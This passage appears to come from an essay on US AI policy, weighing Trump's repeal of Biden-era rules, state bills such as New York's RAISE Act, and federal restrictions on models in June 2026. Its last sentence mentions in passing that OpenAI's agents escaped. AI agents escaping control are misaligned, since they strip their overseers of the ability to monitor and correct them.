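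States also remained free to pass stricter laws after Trump took office. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* points out that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws couldn't find even 50 votes in the Senate. The strictest state bills still failed. The threat of federal action may have contributed, since New York's governor insisted on weakening the RAISE Act in the same month Trump ordered lawsuits against state AI laws. But New York was also copying a law California had already passed, and technology companies had fought the bill for their own reasons.

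Repeal also did not keep the federal government out of frontier AI. Officials forced one model off the market and restricted another in June 2026, without the reporting system Biden had created. They did not restrict training, so Trump's policy may still have prevented a limit on training or on using new models for research. A 20% chance of such a limit under another president looks high for the period before the summer of 2026, but more plausible after OpenAI's agents escaped and more than 1,200 lab employees asked for help slowing down.
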